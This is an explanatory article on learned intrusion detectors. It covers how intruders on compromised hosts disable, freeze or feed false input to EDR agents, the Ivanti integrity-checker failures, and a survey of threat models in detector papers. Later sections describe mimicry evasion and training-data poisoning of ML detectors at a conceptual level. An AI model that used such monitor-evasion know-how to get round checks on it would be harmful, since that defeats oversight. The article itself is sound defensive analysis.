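# Learned intrusion detection on compromised machines: what a detector can guarantee when the attacker controls its sensor or host

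## What does a learned intrusion detector depend on?

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network for signs of unauthorised use. Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data*, trace the research back to 1972, when James Anderson reported to the United States Air Force on the need to detect security breaches. In 1980 Anderson proposed automating the work by isolating abnormal behaviour in a system's audit data. Most commercial products since then have instead compared activity with a library of known attacks. A learned detector learns what normal or malicious behaviour looks like from data instead of relying on written rules. It can therefore flag an attack that nobody has described before, though it usually raises more false alarms. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based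 Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that deep learning accounted for almost none of the research papers on intrusion detection in 2016 and for 65.7% of them in 2024.

Some detectors use network traffic, and others use data that the monitored computer, the host, collects about itself. Host data are more detailed, and network encryption does not obscure them. But an intruder who takes control of the host can also influence the data it collects.

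### From an event to a response

Suppose a company runs its website on a Linux server, and an intruder uses a flaw in the website's code to make the web server program open the file that holds the scrambled passwords of the machine's users. The web server normally reads pages and images and never touches this file, so the action is a good candidate for an alarm.

To open the password file, the program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls all other programs. *LIGHT-HIDS* (2025) describes a learned detector that uses system calls because programs must go through the kernel. At this point the intruder controls only the action itself, and could pick a different file, work more slowly, or act through a program that reads the password file every day.

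The sensor is the component that observes the call, in this case the kernel's audit facility, Linux Audit. The web server's account can't switch it off, but an administrator's account can. In *Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (2005), Vigna and Kruegel noted the same weakness in the audit module of Sun's operating systems, which the administrator account, root, could disable.

Each sensor record gives the time, process, operation and file path. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) points out that intruders who have raised their privileges can typically delete and modify such records at will. Records can also go missing when nobody has touched the log. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that audit software drops events when one process generates them faster than the software can handle. An outsider can also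 write part of a record's content, because a request to a web service carries text chosen by the sender. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns cloud storage, warns that faithful logging carries this text into every program that later reads the log.

A software agent on the host then sends the record to a central service. The stream of these records is called telemetry. Commercial products that work this way, and can also block activity on the host, are called endpoint detection and response (EDR). *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a typical arrangement: each agent registers with a central manager over a connection on which both ends prove their identity, then sends its events through an encrypted channel. The encryption stops a third party on the network from altering the telemetry, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls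 the agent. The agent holds the keys, so the intruder can use them to send correctly encrypted false records.

The central service converts the record into numbers, called features. One method treats the web server and the password file as two points with an arrow between them, and turns the text of their names into lists of numbers so that similar names get similar lists. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes Velox, a small neural network that uses the two lists to predict which type of system call connects the points. An action's score is the prediction error, usually measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the call that occurred. A familiar action with *p* = 0.98 scores 0.02. The web server's reading of the password file would score 6.9 if the network gave it a probability of 0.001.

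A threshold turns the score into a decision. Orthrus, another detector that Bilot and Pasquier helped to build, sets its threshold at the largest error it made on a held-out sample of records. If that error were 5, a score of 6.9 would produce an alert for an analyst to review. Whoever runs the central service, or an intruder who breaks into it, can alter the features, the model, the threshold and the alert. An attacker can also influence the model indirectly through its training data. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used data from users of two commercial security services, found that attackers may enter a system before anyone installs the detector, so that the training logs already contain malicious behaviour and the model may treat it as normal.

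The last link is the response. The central service may order the agent on the host to kill the suspicious process or cut the machine off from the network. If the intruder controls the agent by the time the order arrives, they can discard it and report that it was carried out.

### Three kinds of learned detector

The middle of this chain varies from one detector to another. The oldest kind models sequences of events. Vigna and Kruegel describe an early example that Forrest and colleagues built in 1996. During training, the system collects every distinct run of system calls of a fixed length, and afterwards it raises an alarm at any run that is not in the collection. With runs of three, a program that always performs "open, read, read, close" yields two permitted runs. If the program then performs "open, read, connect", the system raises an alarm. Later systems replaced the collection with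 a neural network that predicts the next event and scores how unexpected the actual event is. *Whetstones* (2026) credits DeepLog, a model of system logs, with introducing this approach, and itself predicts eight fields of each event jointly, so that an alert identifies which field was unexpected.

A second kind of detector works on a provenance graph, as in the web server example. The graph's nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its links are the recorded interactions between them. Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026), in *PIDSMAKER*, reimplemented eight such detectors and found that they share a pipeline. The software builds the graph from audit logs, simplifies it, converts names and paths into numbers, and splits the graph into time windows. A model then trains on benign activity, usually by predicting the type of a node or link, and large prediction errors become alerts.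 The graph gives context that a sequence within one process lacks. For example, a password file read by the backup program has different neighbours in the graph from one read by a newly downloaded program.

Detectors in factories, vehicles and robots often work on physical readings such as pressure, speed or position. A model reconstructs or forecasts what the sensors should report, and the detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual *y* − *ŷ*, the difference between the reported and expected values, exceeds a threshold. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of a surgical robot, proposes a detector of this type that would forecast the robot's movement over the next 20 frames of telemetry, but does not evaluate it. The telemetry is normal until the attacker alters it, so a forecast gains at most the time between the first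 false frame and the moment when the deviation crosses the threshold. For a gradual alteration, the study estimates this time at three to ten frames, or some tens of milliseconds, which is too short for a surgeon to react but long enough for an automatic cut-off.

Two rates describe how well any of these detectors performs, the share of malicious items it flags (the detection rate) and the share of harmless items it flags (the false-alarm rate). Adjusting the threshold to improve one worsens the other. When Xiao and colleagues staged an attack on a Windows test machine, the graph detector Kairos flagged 42 of 44 malicious nodes on average, a detection rate of 95%. It also flagged 2,821 of 23,573 harmless nodes, a false-alarm rate of 12%. Because harmless nodes far outnumbered malicious ones, only about one in 68 flagged nodes belonged to the attack.

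On the same data, Orthrus flagged one malicious node and about three harmless ones. It still ranked malicious nodes above harmless ones slightly better than Kairos did, so its low detection rate came from a strict threshold rather than a poor model. An intruder who could change the threshold would not need to tamper with the model to avoid detection.

### Evading a detector and attacking it

Both rates come from tests in which the records are accurate. Outside the laboratory, their accuracy depends on the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must behave correctly for its security claims to hold. *MirGuard* (2025), a graph detector, includes the operating system, the auditing framework and the graph analysis tools in this base, and assumes that all of them work correctly from installation onwards. Most published detectors of its type make some form of this assumption. Vigna and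 Kruegel explain that designers rely on the operating system because it controls access to memory and files, so its audit data are hard to falsify unless an attacker compromises the kernel.

In the web server example, the base also includes the agent, its encryption keys, the central service, the training data and the model file. It does not include the web server program, where the intruder starts. A takeover is the moment when the intruder gains enough privilege to control the sensor or its host. From then on, the intruder controls part of the base.

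This boundary separates two ways of defeating a detector. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003) defines evasion as disguising malicious activity so that the detector fails to recognise it. Attacking a detector, also called detector compromise, means tampering with the detector or with components it relies on so that it does not detect or report the activity. An intruder who reads the password file through the backup program is evading the detector, while one who removes the record of that read has compromised it, even if the model and its code are unchanged.

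Countermeasures against evasion and tampering conflict. A detector inside the host has a detailed view, which makes it harder to evade, but it is poorly isolated from the intruder. A detector on the network is safer from tampering but has little information about what happens within the machine. Fifteen years later, Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues likewise concluded that host detectors have excellent visibility but poor isolation, and that an attacker with access to the system can mislead or disable them.

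Moving the detector into the kernel gives it only limited protection. Garfinkel and Rosenblum observed that many operating systems let privileged programs write directly to kernel memory, and that blocking this access breaks legitimate software. They also noted that a host detector generally "fails open" when it crashes, so the machine keeps running unmonitored. Their solution was to move the detector outside the monitored machine, where it could still inspect the machine's memory.

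Practitioners have recently adopted much the same distinction. MITRE's ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, long filed both under one heading, "Defense Evasion". Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, split that heading into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Stealth covers hiding actions so that they look like normal behaviour. Defense Impairment covers breaking security mechanisms, pipelines and tooling so that defenders cannot see, or cannot trust, what is happening.

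The distinction matters because better learning can help against evasion but cannot, on its own, help against false input. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm exactly when an attack has occurred, provided its records are true and complete. On Monday night nothing unusual happens on the web server, and the classifier raises no alarm. On Tuesday night an intruder who has taken over the machine reads the password file. The compromised agent withholds that record and sends the rest, so the central service receives the same records as on Monday. Given the same input, the classifier again raises no alarm and misses the attack.

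Lowering the threshold does not solve this, because the classifier works only on records. If the records of the attack are identical to those of a quiet night, the classifier must return the same verdict for both at any threshold. If the false records follow the same distribution as normal ones, the detection rate for this attack equals the false-alarm rate, so a detector that raises false alarms 1% of the time catches the intruder 1% of the time, by chance. More training data does not help, since the input contains no difference to learn. In *SoK*, a survey of host-based detection, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) make a similar point about formally verified systems. A proof guarantees that the output is correct relative to the input, but not that the input is true or complete.

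### What an intruder can do to the evidence

The Tuesday intruder needed enough control to produce a believable stream that no other evidence contradicted. A firewall log showing a large transfer from the web server, for example, would have exposed the deception. How much a detector can still guarantee therefore depends on how much of the evidence the intruder controls. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four capabilities.

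Changing file metadata is the most modest form of tampering. Intruders change a file's dates so that a new program looks old. This needs only ordinary rights over the file, and if the kernel remains intact, its audit facility can still record the system call that changed the date. The record then contradicts the false date, although some harmless operations, such as copying a file with its original date, leave the same mismatch.

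An attacker who deletes or delays individual records leaves the log incomplete. This usually requires administrator rights, but an attacker may cause losses earlier by running a process that overloads the audit software. The harm depends on what else the defender collects. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of automated investigation, complete telemetry could support 97.3% of an attacker's actions, while the records left after targeted suppression could support 85.3%.

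An intruder who takes over a logger or host can also invent records from then on, but cannot alter or delete records the machine had already sent elsewhere. In *APTInvestBench*, network telemetry alone supported 37.3% of the actions, which gives a rough idea of how much a defender loses by discarding everything the host reports and keeping only network data.

To control all sensors, an attacker must take over every reporting machine or the system that configures their sensors. No independent record then remains to expose a false one. Heinzl and Nissl conclude that records alone cannot establish that an unobserved event occurred.

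Their four capabilities concern the evidence. A learned detector also gives the intruder the detector's process and the model inside it as targets. An intruder who controls these can change the verdict while leaving every record intact. Taking over the monitored host provides this control if the detector runs there, but a detector on a central service requires a separate takeover. An intruder can also influence the model earlier, without controlling it, by planting misleading activity in the training data.

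The scale in the table below excludes evasion, because the records of disguised activity are still true. The numbers roughly follow the order in which an intruder spreading from one machine would gain each capability. They do not measure strength, and the capabilities overlap. For example, an intruder may control the detector while most sensors remain uncompromised.

| Capability | What the defender loses | When the intruder gains it |
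|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing file metadata | Reliable dates and attributes on files | Before takeover, with ordinary rights over the file |
| 2. Deleting or delaying records | A complete and timely log | Usually at takeover; sometimes earlier, by overloading the audit software |
| 3. Controlling one logger or host | The truth of what that source reports from then on | At takeover of that logger or host |
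| 4. Controlling all sensors | Any independent record that could expose a false one | After takeover of every reporting machine, or of the system that configures their sensors |
| 5. Controlling the detector process and its model | The verdict, even when the records are true | At takeover of the host if the detector runs there; otherwise at takeover of the central service |

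## What do intruders do to detectors on machines they control?

Most of the evidence comes from attacks with ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand payment for the key. Ransomware gangs often disable a machine's security software shortly before they encrypt its files. In March 2026 the security company ESET published a study of almost 90 "EDR killers", the tools criminals use to do this. Attackers typically gain high privileges on a machine before they run one, so a successful use usually means they already controlled the machine.

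### The tools and who chooses them

ESET compiled its sample from its products' telemetry and from incidents its staff investigated, and counted only tools that criminals were actively using. The total therefore measures the variety of tools, not the rate of attacks. It can include only tools that ESET noticed, and ESET sells the kind of software these tools disable.

Fifty-four of the tools exploit a flawed driver, and between them they use 35 different drivers. A driver is a program that runs inside the kernel, usually to operate a piece of hardware. EDR products protect their own processes, so an administrator can't always close them, but code with the kernel's authority can. Attackers therefore bring a legitimate driver with a known weakness to the victim's machine and exploit it to gain that authority. Because the drivers are legitimate products, blocking them too broadly can break software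 that a business needs.

Another 15 tools are ordinary, freely available programs, many of them made to remove malware that hides in the kernel. They can end protected processes, some through a simple graphical interface. Seven more are scripts that misuse the operating system's own administrative functions, a method that ESET now associates mainly with less skilled criminals. These three groups total 76 tools, and ESET does not itemise the rest. It also describes a smaller but growing class of tools that freeze the security software or block its connection to the central service without touching the kernel.

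In many ransomware gangs, operators write the encryption software and often negotiate with victims, while affiliates break into networks and pay the operators a share of the ransom. ESET found that affiliates usually choose the EDR killer, so gangs with more affiliates use a wider range of these tools. Affiliates can adapt published code or buy a finished product for hundreds to thousands of dollars. In March, ESET knew of only one such gang, the defunct RansomHub, whose operators had supplied their own EDR killer.

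Three months later, ESET's *Killing me gently* (2026) qualified that finding by showing that the operators of The Gentlemen, a gang that emerged in late 2025, maintain a suite of EDR killers for their affiliates. ESET had suspected this since February, and a leak of the gang's internal data in May confirmed it. The suite includes at least eight variants of an in-house tool, and the operators often adapt newly published techniques within days. An affiliate of such a gang needs little skill to disable a detector.

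### Why a short blind period is enough

These criminals could instead try to make their encryption software undetectable, which would be evasion in the sense used above. ESET gives several reasons why they rarely do. Encryption software has to change many files quickly, which is hard to disguise. Gangs also rebuild the software often and would have to test each new version against security products. A separate tool that disables the security software removes all its layers of protection at once and lets the gang keep the encryption software simple. The gang needs only a short, reliable period without interference to encrypt the files.

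Some of the effort that once went into disguising malware now goes into disguising EDR killers, which their developers encrypt and obfuscate. This helps protect the tool until it has compromised the detector. If the tool fails, attackers try another. ESET saw the Warlock gang bring dozens of tools to a single intrusion.

Intruders also time their attacks. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, found that attackers launched 88.1% of ransomware outside business hours. Across all types of case, the median time from the start of an attack to its detection was three days. If attackers disable the sensor only at the end, the detector has true records of everything they did before that. But this period can be very short. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026) reports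 that in some attacks the gangs DragonForce and Akira went from first breach to ransomware in under an hour.

### How widespread the practice is

The same article summarises a study by Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection. Halcyon concluded in July 2026 that disabling EDR before encryption, once a specialist skill, had become standard practice among the leading gangs. It counted 1,988 attacks that gangs publicly claimed in the second quarter. The five most active gangs, Qilin, The Gentlemen, DragonForce, Akira and LockBit, claimed 871 of these (44%), and ESET has found EDR killers in intrusions linked to all five.

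That 44% is not the share of attacks in which a detector was disabled, because smaller gangs use the tools too and affiliates of the large ones differ. The backup and security company Acronis made this point about Qilin in November, according to Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Crews Switch Off Security Tools Before They Encrypt, Acronis Finds*. The claims come from criminals, and the vendors who count them disagree. Halcyon ranked Qilin first for the quarter, while Di Liberto (2026), in *Ransomware and Cyber Extortion in Q2 2026*, a report for the security company ReliaQuest, put The Gentlemen first. Di Liberto also describes the return of DeadLock, a gang that disables EDR from within the kernel and named 75 victims in June after eleven months of silence.

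MITRE has no security product to sell, and its ATT&CK catalogue entry *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than 120 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have interfered with security tools or settings. The list extends well beyond ransomware. APT29, the group behind the SolarWinds compromise, disabled services belonging to security monitoring products, and Salt Typhoon turned off logging. MITRE draws on published reports, many of them from vendors. The cases vary in seriousness, and some of the listed programs only weaken a browser's settings.

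Intruders often do not need to disable anything. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29.35% of its cases. Logs were missing even more often, most commonly because they were generally unavailable. Cases where organisations had not kept logs long enough doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep records for only seven days, or even 24 hours, by default. A gap in the logs is therefore weak evidence of tampering on its own. Most of the organisations in these cases were small, so the figures may not hold for large companies with their own security teams.

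The sources cited here do not include a figure for the share of intrusions in which the attacker disables the detector. But the practice is common enough among the most active gangs that a defender should expect it, and should not treat an attacker who controls the sensor's host as a rare case.

### Four effects on the detector

ESET sorts the tools by how they work, but sorting them by the state they leave the detector in is more useful to someone who relies on its verdicts.

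An intruder can stop the detector by ending its process or restarting the machine without loading it, and no further records arrive. The central service keeps what it has already received, which may include the last events before the detector stopped, such as a privileged login or the installation of a new driver. Hinton quotes Acronis's warning that a control "may not be able to report that it has been disabled". Acronis therefore advises defenders to monitor independently for detectors that stop reporting, and to investigate when one fails around the time of such an event.

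Freezing the detector leaves its process in place but unresponsive. A check that tests only whether the detector is running would pass it as healthy, although it is no longer observing or sending anything. A frozen detector looks the same to the central service as a stopped one.

An intruder can cut the detector off from its central service while it keeps running on the machine. The detector may still recognise an attack, and may block some activity by itself, but its alerts do not reach the service, and the service cannot use the agent to isolate the machine. MITRE records that Salt Typhoon stopped devices from sending their logs to the systems that collect them. Undelivered records on the machine could help an investigator later if the intruder has not deleted them.

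In the last case, which is the hardest to notice, the intruder leaves the detector running but falsifies its input or settings. The agent continues to check in, and the machine looks healthy and quiet to the defender. Some of the driver-based tools in ESET's sample switch off the kernel notifications that security software relies on to learn of new events, without ending any process. The group APT41 has hidden malicious processes from Windows logging, according to MITRE, and a program called Waterbear conceals processes and network connections from a security product. Other intruders add their own files to the list that the product skips, or replace its current detection rules with older ones. The best-known case involving physical equipment is Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

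| Effect | What the central service receives | What a check on the machine would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Nothing after the last records | No agent running |
| Frozen | Nothing new | An agent that appears to be running |
| Cut off | Nothing new | A working agent, perhaps with undelivered alerts |
| Left running on false input or settings | Regular, believable records | A working agent that reports no problem |

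The right-hand column assumes that the intruder has not tampered with the check itself. If the check runs on the same machine, an intruder with enough privilege can falsify its result as well.

When the agent is stopped, frozen or cut off, a learned detector on the central service has no new events to score and raises no alarm, but a separate monitor can notice the missing telemetry. When the agent runs on false input, as on the Tuesday night in the web server example, telemetry keeps arriving, so that monitor finds nothing missing. ESET's statistics probably understate how often this happens, because a successful deception leaves fewer traces for a vendor to count.

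### How MITRE now classifies these attacks

In MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, a tactic is an attacker's goal and a technique is a way of achieving it. When MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion in April 2026, it also changed the technique numbers, so those in older reports no longer match the catalogue. Attacks on detectors used to fall under technique T1562, as MITRE's *Impair Defenses* (2020) shows. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that MITRE merged T1562 into a new technique, T1685 (Disable or Modify Tools). T1685 belongs to the tactic Defense Impairment (TA0112).

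Stealth, the other half of the split, kept the old tactic's number, TA0005, according to the table in Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*. A company that searches its alerts for TA0005 will therefore still get results, but they will no longer cover attacks on the detector itself. ESET's March study used version 18, so its codes for EDR killers are among the retired ones. MITRE released the current version, 20, on 13 October 2026.

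T1685 covers all four effects. Its definition includes stopping services, making tools non-functional, interfering with log forwarding and manipulating the telemetry that detectors use. Two neighbouring techniques cover changes to a system's firewall (T1686) and the use of software flaws to end or bypass security processes (T1687). MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) notes that preventive controls cannot easily mitigate T1687. A single number for all four effects suits a catalogue of attacker behaviour, but it doesn't tell a defender whether to look for missing telemetry or for false telemetry that looks normal.

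### A checker that found nothing wrong

Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool is a well-documented example of a detector that was still running on compromised machines. It checks Connect Secure, Ivanti's gateway through which employees reach their company's network from outside. The tool takes a snapshot of the gateway's files and flags any that are new or changed. Ivanti provides an internal version, built into the device, and an external one.

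In January 2024 the security company Volexity reported that attackers were combining two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure gateways to run commands without logging in. On 29 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory with the FBI and agencies in four other countries. The advisory, *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, reported that Ivanti's internal integrity checker and the previous version of its external one had both failed to detect compromises during several investigations. Investigators found web shells, scripts that let an attacker send commands to a server through its web pages, on devices where the checker had found no mismatched files.

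The intruders deceived the checker in at least two ways. In some cases they altered the internal checker's list of files to skip, so that it ignored the files they had planted. MITRE records the same tactic in its entry on this campaign. Other devices showed signs that the intruders had overwritten files, changed their dates and restored the system to what the advisory calls a "clean state". A later scan could then compare every file correctly and still miss the break-in, because the files no longer held any trace of it. CISA warned that the scans could create "a false sense of security".

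CISA researchers also installed a downloadable virtual version of the gateway on a network without internet access and attacked it through the published flaws. They gained full administrative control, bypassed the integrity checks, and kept their access through factory resets and upgrades. Their foothold sat on an encrypted part of the drive, while the checker made the installation look clean. To rule out such a foothold, an administrator would have had to decrypt that part and compare it with a clean copy, which CISA said was not easy at the time. The advisory recommended assuming that a sophisticated intruder might still be present even on a reset device.

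Ivanti rejected this conclusion. It argued that an attacker who tried the technique remotely on a customer's gateway would lose the connection and so would not gain lasting access. Neither Ivanti nor its security partners knew of an intruder who had kept access after the recommended updates and resets. Mandiant, a security company that worked with Ivanti, had seen a few attempts, which all failed because the attackers' code did not handle a mismatch between encryption keys. These failures offer limited reassurance, since the attackers could correct their code.

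CISA and Ivanti disagreed about whether an intruder could survive a reset, but they were closer on the checker itself. CyberScoop's *Ivanti integrity checker tool needs latest update to work* quotes a company spokesperson who said that the tool was no "magic bullet" and could not necessarily detect an intruder once the device had returned to a clean state. Two days before the advisory, Ivanti had released an improved external version of the checker, which CISA told customers to run. Ivanti also acknowledged that factory resets of virtual gateways had not consistently worked, and advised customers to install a new copy instead. CISA had tested a virtual gateway, so its result may be weaker evidence about the hardware models.

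Later reports strengthened the case against relying on the checker. In March 2025 CISA (2025) described RESURGE, malware that it associated with a newer flaw in the same gateways. RESURGE survives reboots and contains commands that manipulate the integrity checks. CISA's technical analysis, *MAR 25993211.r1.v1.CLEAR* (2025), also found a component that tampers with the device's logs, so an investigator could not rely on those either. Ivanti's position on resets held up fairly well, since CISA still recommended a factory reset for the highest confidence and, for virtual gateways, a reset from an external image known to be clean.

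AHA's *CISA report updates findings on RESURGE malware attacks* dates CISA's next update to 26 February 2026. The new analysis found that RESURGE can lie dormant until its controller connects, which helps it escape routine scans. Two years after the first advisory, a clean scan was therefore still not enough to show that a device was clean. HSToday's *CISA Issues Updated RESURGE Malware Analysis Highlighting a Stealthy but Active Threat* quotes a CISA official's warning that the malware can remain undetected on the gateways.

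The Ivanti tool compared files with their expected content and used no learned model, so its failure cannot be blamed on poor learning. It failed because the intruder controlled both the files it read and the list of files to skip. A neural network in its place would have received the same restored files and skipped the same entries. CISA said more generally that if a device's own software can modify the tool that validates it, the only way to restore a basis for trust is to return the device to its manufacturer.

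Unlike this checker, many learned detectors watch continuously. A detector that sends its records elsewhere as events happen could preserve evidence of a web shell that the intruder later removes. How much it preserves depends on how soon the intruder takes control. A ransomware affiliate may spend days on a network before disabling the sensor, but the Ivanti flaws let attackers run commands with elevated privileges almost as soon as they entered, so a detector on the gateway might have recorded very little before they could interfere with it. Volexity first noticed the campaign in December 2023 from outside the gateway, when its network monitoring showed an intruder moving between a customer's machines.

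## What do published detectors assume about their data?

Papers on host detectors rarely consider an attacker like those in the ransomware and Ivanti cases. They usually assume that the log is complete and accurate, and measure how well a model finds attacks in it. Heinzl and Nissl checked how common this assumption is.

### An audit of detector papers

They searched OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, on 23 and 24 October 2026, and kept 1,003 of the 4,869 security records they found. For each kind of detection or investigation system, they took the three papers with the highest citation rate from each of three periods between 2000 and 2026. They added every system that their survey names, a hand-picked list of landmark systems, and every retained system paper on clocks, incomplete data or tampering with evidence. This gave 175 papers. They checked 160 of them in full text by searching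 for keywords, then reading the matching passages and the threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do.

Thirty-eight of these papers describe systems, built since provenance graphs came into use, that detect or investigate attacks using host records. In 28 of them (74%), the researchers trust the kernel, the audit framework or the stored logs, rely on guarantees from the capture system, or put tampering with the evidence out of scope. None of the 38 states which of its conclusions would still hold if an attacker had deleted, delayed or forged records. Twenty of the 28 use learning or language models and the other eight use written rules or queries, so the assumption is not limited to learned systems.

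The remaining ten papers do not state such an assumption, but this makes little practical difference, because their software also has to work with whatever records arrive. Another 14 papers, many of them older, model the normal behaviour of users or programs, as Forrest's system-call detector did. They do not mention the integrity of their data, and their software has to work with whatever records arrive too.

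None of the 52 audited papers whose systems use host records specifies when its conclusions still hold if records arrive late or not at all. The EagleEye paper notes that one or two missing events can change how its detector classifies a pattern, but the rule-based detector HOLMES still flagged an attack scenario whose records lacked relevant events.

The sample favours well-known papers, so the 74% describes only these papers. A keyword search can also miss a condition that a paper states in unusual words. But the finding that no detector paper states what survives tampering is fairly robust, because the sample deliberately includes every retained system paper on the manipulation of evidence.

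Researchers trust the kernel, the audit framework or the logs in eight of the 20 audited papers on reconstructing an attack after an alert. Among the exceptions, Martignoni and colleagues assume that the operating system is compromised and examine it from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Purohit and colleagues consider an attacker with administrator rights who tampers with the program that traces activity.

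### Four recent threat models

The wording of the assumption varies, and some researchers qualify it. In *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025) trust the kernel and the monitoring components and assume the machine starts out clean. They accept that attackers may try to subvert the monitoring, but argue that the log can capture the attempt before it succeeds.

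In *Cutting the Fuse*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that reduces an alert to the few links in the provenance graph that an analyst should consider blocking. They assume that the audit data are complete, but acknowledge that this may not hold everywhere, because attackers may tamper with logging or exploit its blind spots. The tool uses only the graph it receives, so it cannot recommend blocking a link that the log omits.

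*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stronger adversary, which can exploit unknown flaws, use the system's own tools and imitate harmless behaviour. But it cannot alter logs once the system has generated and collected them, and attacks on the integrity of the trusted computing base are out of scope. The paper also assumes a short period without attacks in which the detector can learn normal behaviour.

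In *LODESTONE* (November 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues match events on a host to published reports about attackers. They assume an honest kernel and untampered logs. In support, they cite tamper-evident logging, which makes later changes to a log detectable. They note that their system cannot infer unrecorded behaviour.

A ransomware affiliate who buys a finished EDR killer already has more power than any of these threat models allows.

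### How well the assumption holds up

Assuming that the log is accurate makes sense in laboratory tests. If the records might be false, researchers could not tell whether the sensor or the model caused a missed attack. A fixed log also lets them compare several models on the same input, and the assumption leaves the protection of logs to researchers who specialise in it.

Wang and colleagues' argument goes further because it concerns real machines. In the web server example, the record of the theft could leave the machine before the intruder becomes administrator. But this helps only if the detector is already running when the intruder arrives, the sensor records the early steps, the records leave the machine in time, and the model gives them a high score. There is evidence against relying on three of these conditions.

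Intruders sometimes break into a machine before the detector is installed. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues could not determine how an attacker who was stealing information from a customer's Windows machine had gotten in.

Even when a sensor is running, the log may not contain the attack. Many detector papers use logs from exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which a team staged attacks on monitored machines. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found no records matching two attacks listed in the exercise reports, one on 12 April 2018 and the other on 17 May 2019. The attacks may have failed, or the sensor may have missed them. The gap is more worrying because nothing suggests tampering and the exercises were meant to produce complete data.

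The model may also miss early steps that the sensor recorded. Xiao and colleagues studied a campaign that broke into more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. They trained five detectors on four days of one victim's logs from before the attack, then tested them on the first day of the attack. Orthrus flagged 9 of 31,729 malicious nodes, and Flash, another graph detector, flagged 111. Nodlink, which looks for unusual processes with a focus on their command lines, caught 86% of the malicious processes but also flagged 39,830 harmless ones. Early records may therefore help an investigator later without triggering an alarm in time to stop the intruder.

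Records from before a takeover deserve more trust than later ones, but a verdict from one of these detectors doesn't show which records came before it, and the analyst may not know when the takeover happened. Heinzl and Nissl suggest that papers may leave such matters unstated because researchers usually replay recorded datasets offline, which hides the question of how the records were captured and delivered.

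### Mimicry, where the log stays honest

Most research on deceiving learned host detectors concerns mimicry, in which the attacker makes malicious activity resemble normal activity. The attacker chooses the actions, but the kernel still records them accurately, so mimicry evades the detector without compromising it. Heinzl and Nissl note that researchers first described mimicry for system-call detectors and later showed it for provenance graphs.

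The detector described earlier stores runs of three system calls and raises an alarm at "open, read, connect". If its permitted runs include "open, read, read" and "read, read, connect", an intruder can avoid the alarm by adding a needless second read. The sequence becomes "open, read, read, connect", and the detector permits both of its runs, so the theft takes place without an alarm even though the log is accurate.

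Graph detectors are vulnerable because they represent each process partly through its neighbours. A simplified detector might score a process by averaging its neighbours, counting each unusual one as 1 and each ordinary one as 0. A malicious process with four unusual neighbours scores 1. If it also opens 36 ordinary files, its score drops to 4/40, or 0.1. Real models use vectors and learned weights, but ordinary links can dilute unusual ones in the same way.

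*MirGuard* measured this effect on three earlier graph detectors and on its own detector. It added links between malicious and harmless nodes in the test data, changing a set proportion of the graph. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | No attack | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
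| Threatrace | 0.949 | 0.813 | 0.749 | 0.489 |
| MAGIC | 0.970 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.533 |
| FLASH | 0.972 | 0.837 | 0.759 | 0.657 |
| *MirGuard* | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.887 |

As a defence, MirGuard trains on altered copies of the graph. It adds and removes nodes and links at random, but only in ways that could occur on a real machine. For example, a process may read a file, but a file cannot open a network connection. The model learns to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same graph and different descriptions to unrelated graphs. It then groups the normal descriptions into clusters and measures how far each new node lies from the nearest cluster.

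These results probably overstate what a mimicry attack would achieve, because editing a dataset is easier than performing thousands of extra actions unnoticed, as MirGuard's developers note for the larger changes. However, they tested every detector against the same general kinds of attack, and an attacker who tailored the changes to MirGuard might do better against it.

Wu and colleagues propose a different remedy. When the detector misses a disguised attack, their software searches for the smallest set of links whose removal would make the detector flag the attack. An analyst checks whether those links were the disguise, and the detector then trains on the attack both with and without them.

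An attacker who uses mimicry still leaves the real attack in the log. Wu and colleagues argue that attackers can easily fake a file's name but can hardly fake the causal chain between steps without breaking the attack. This argument fails after a takeover, because the intruder can write a false chain into the records without performing it, or leave out the true one. MirGuard does not protect against this either, because a model trained to tolerate added links cannot restore an attack that is missing from the records.

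### Poisoned training records

An intruder who controls the training records can influence the detector's verdicts on future events, and may also influence verdicts on other machines that share the model. Xiao and colleagues studied services with about 15,000 users and considered a separate detector for each machine impractical.

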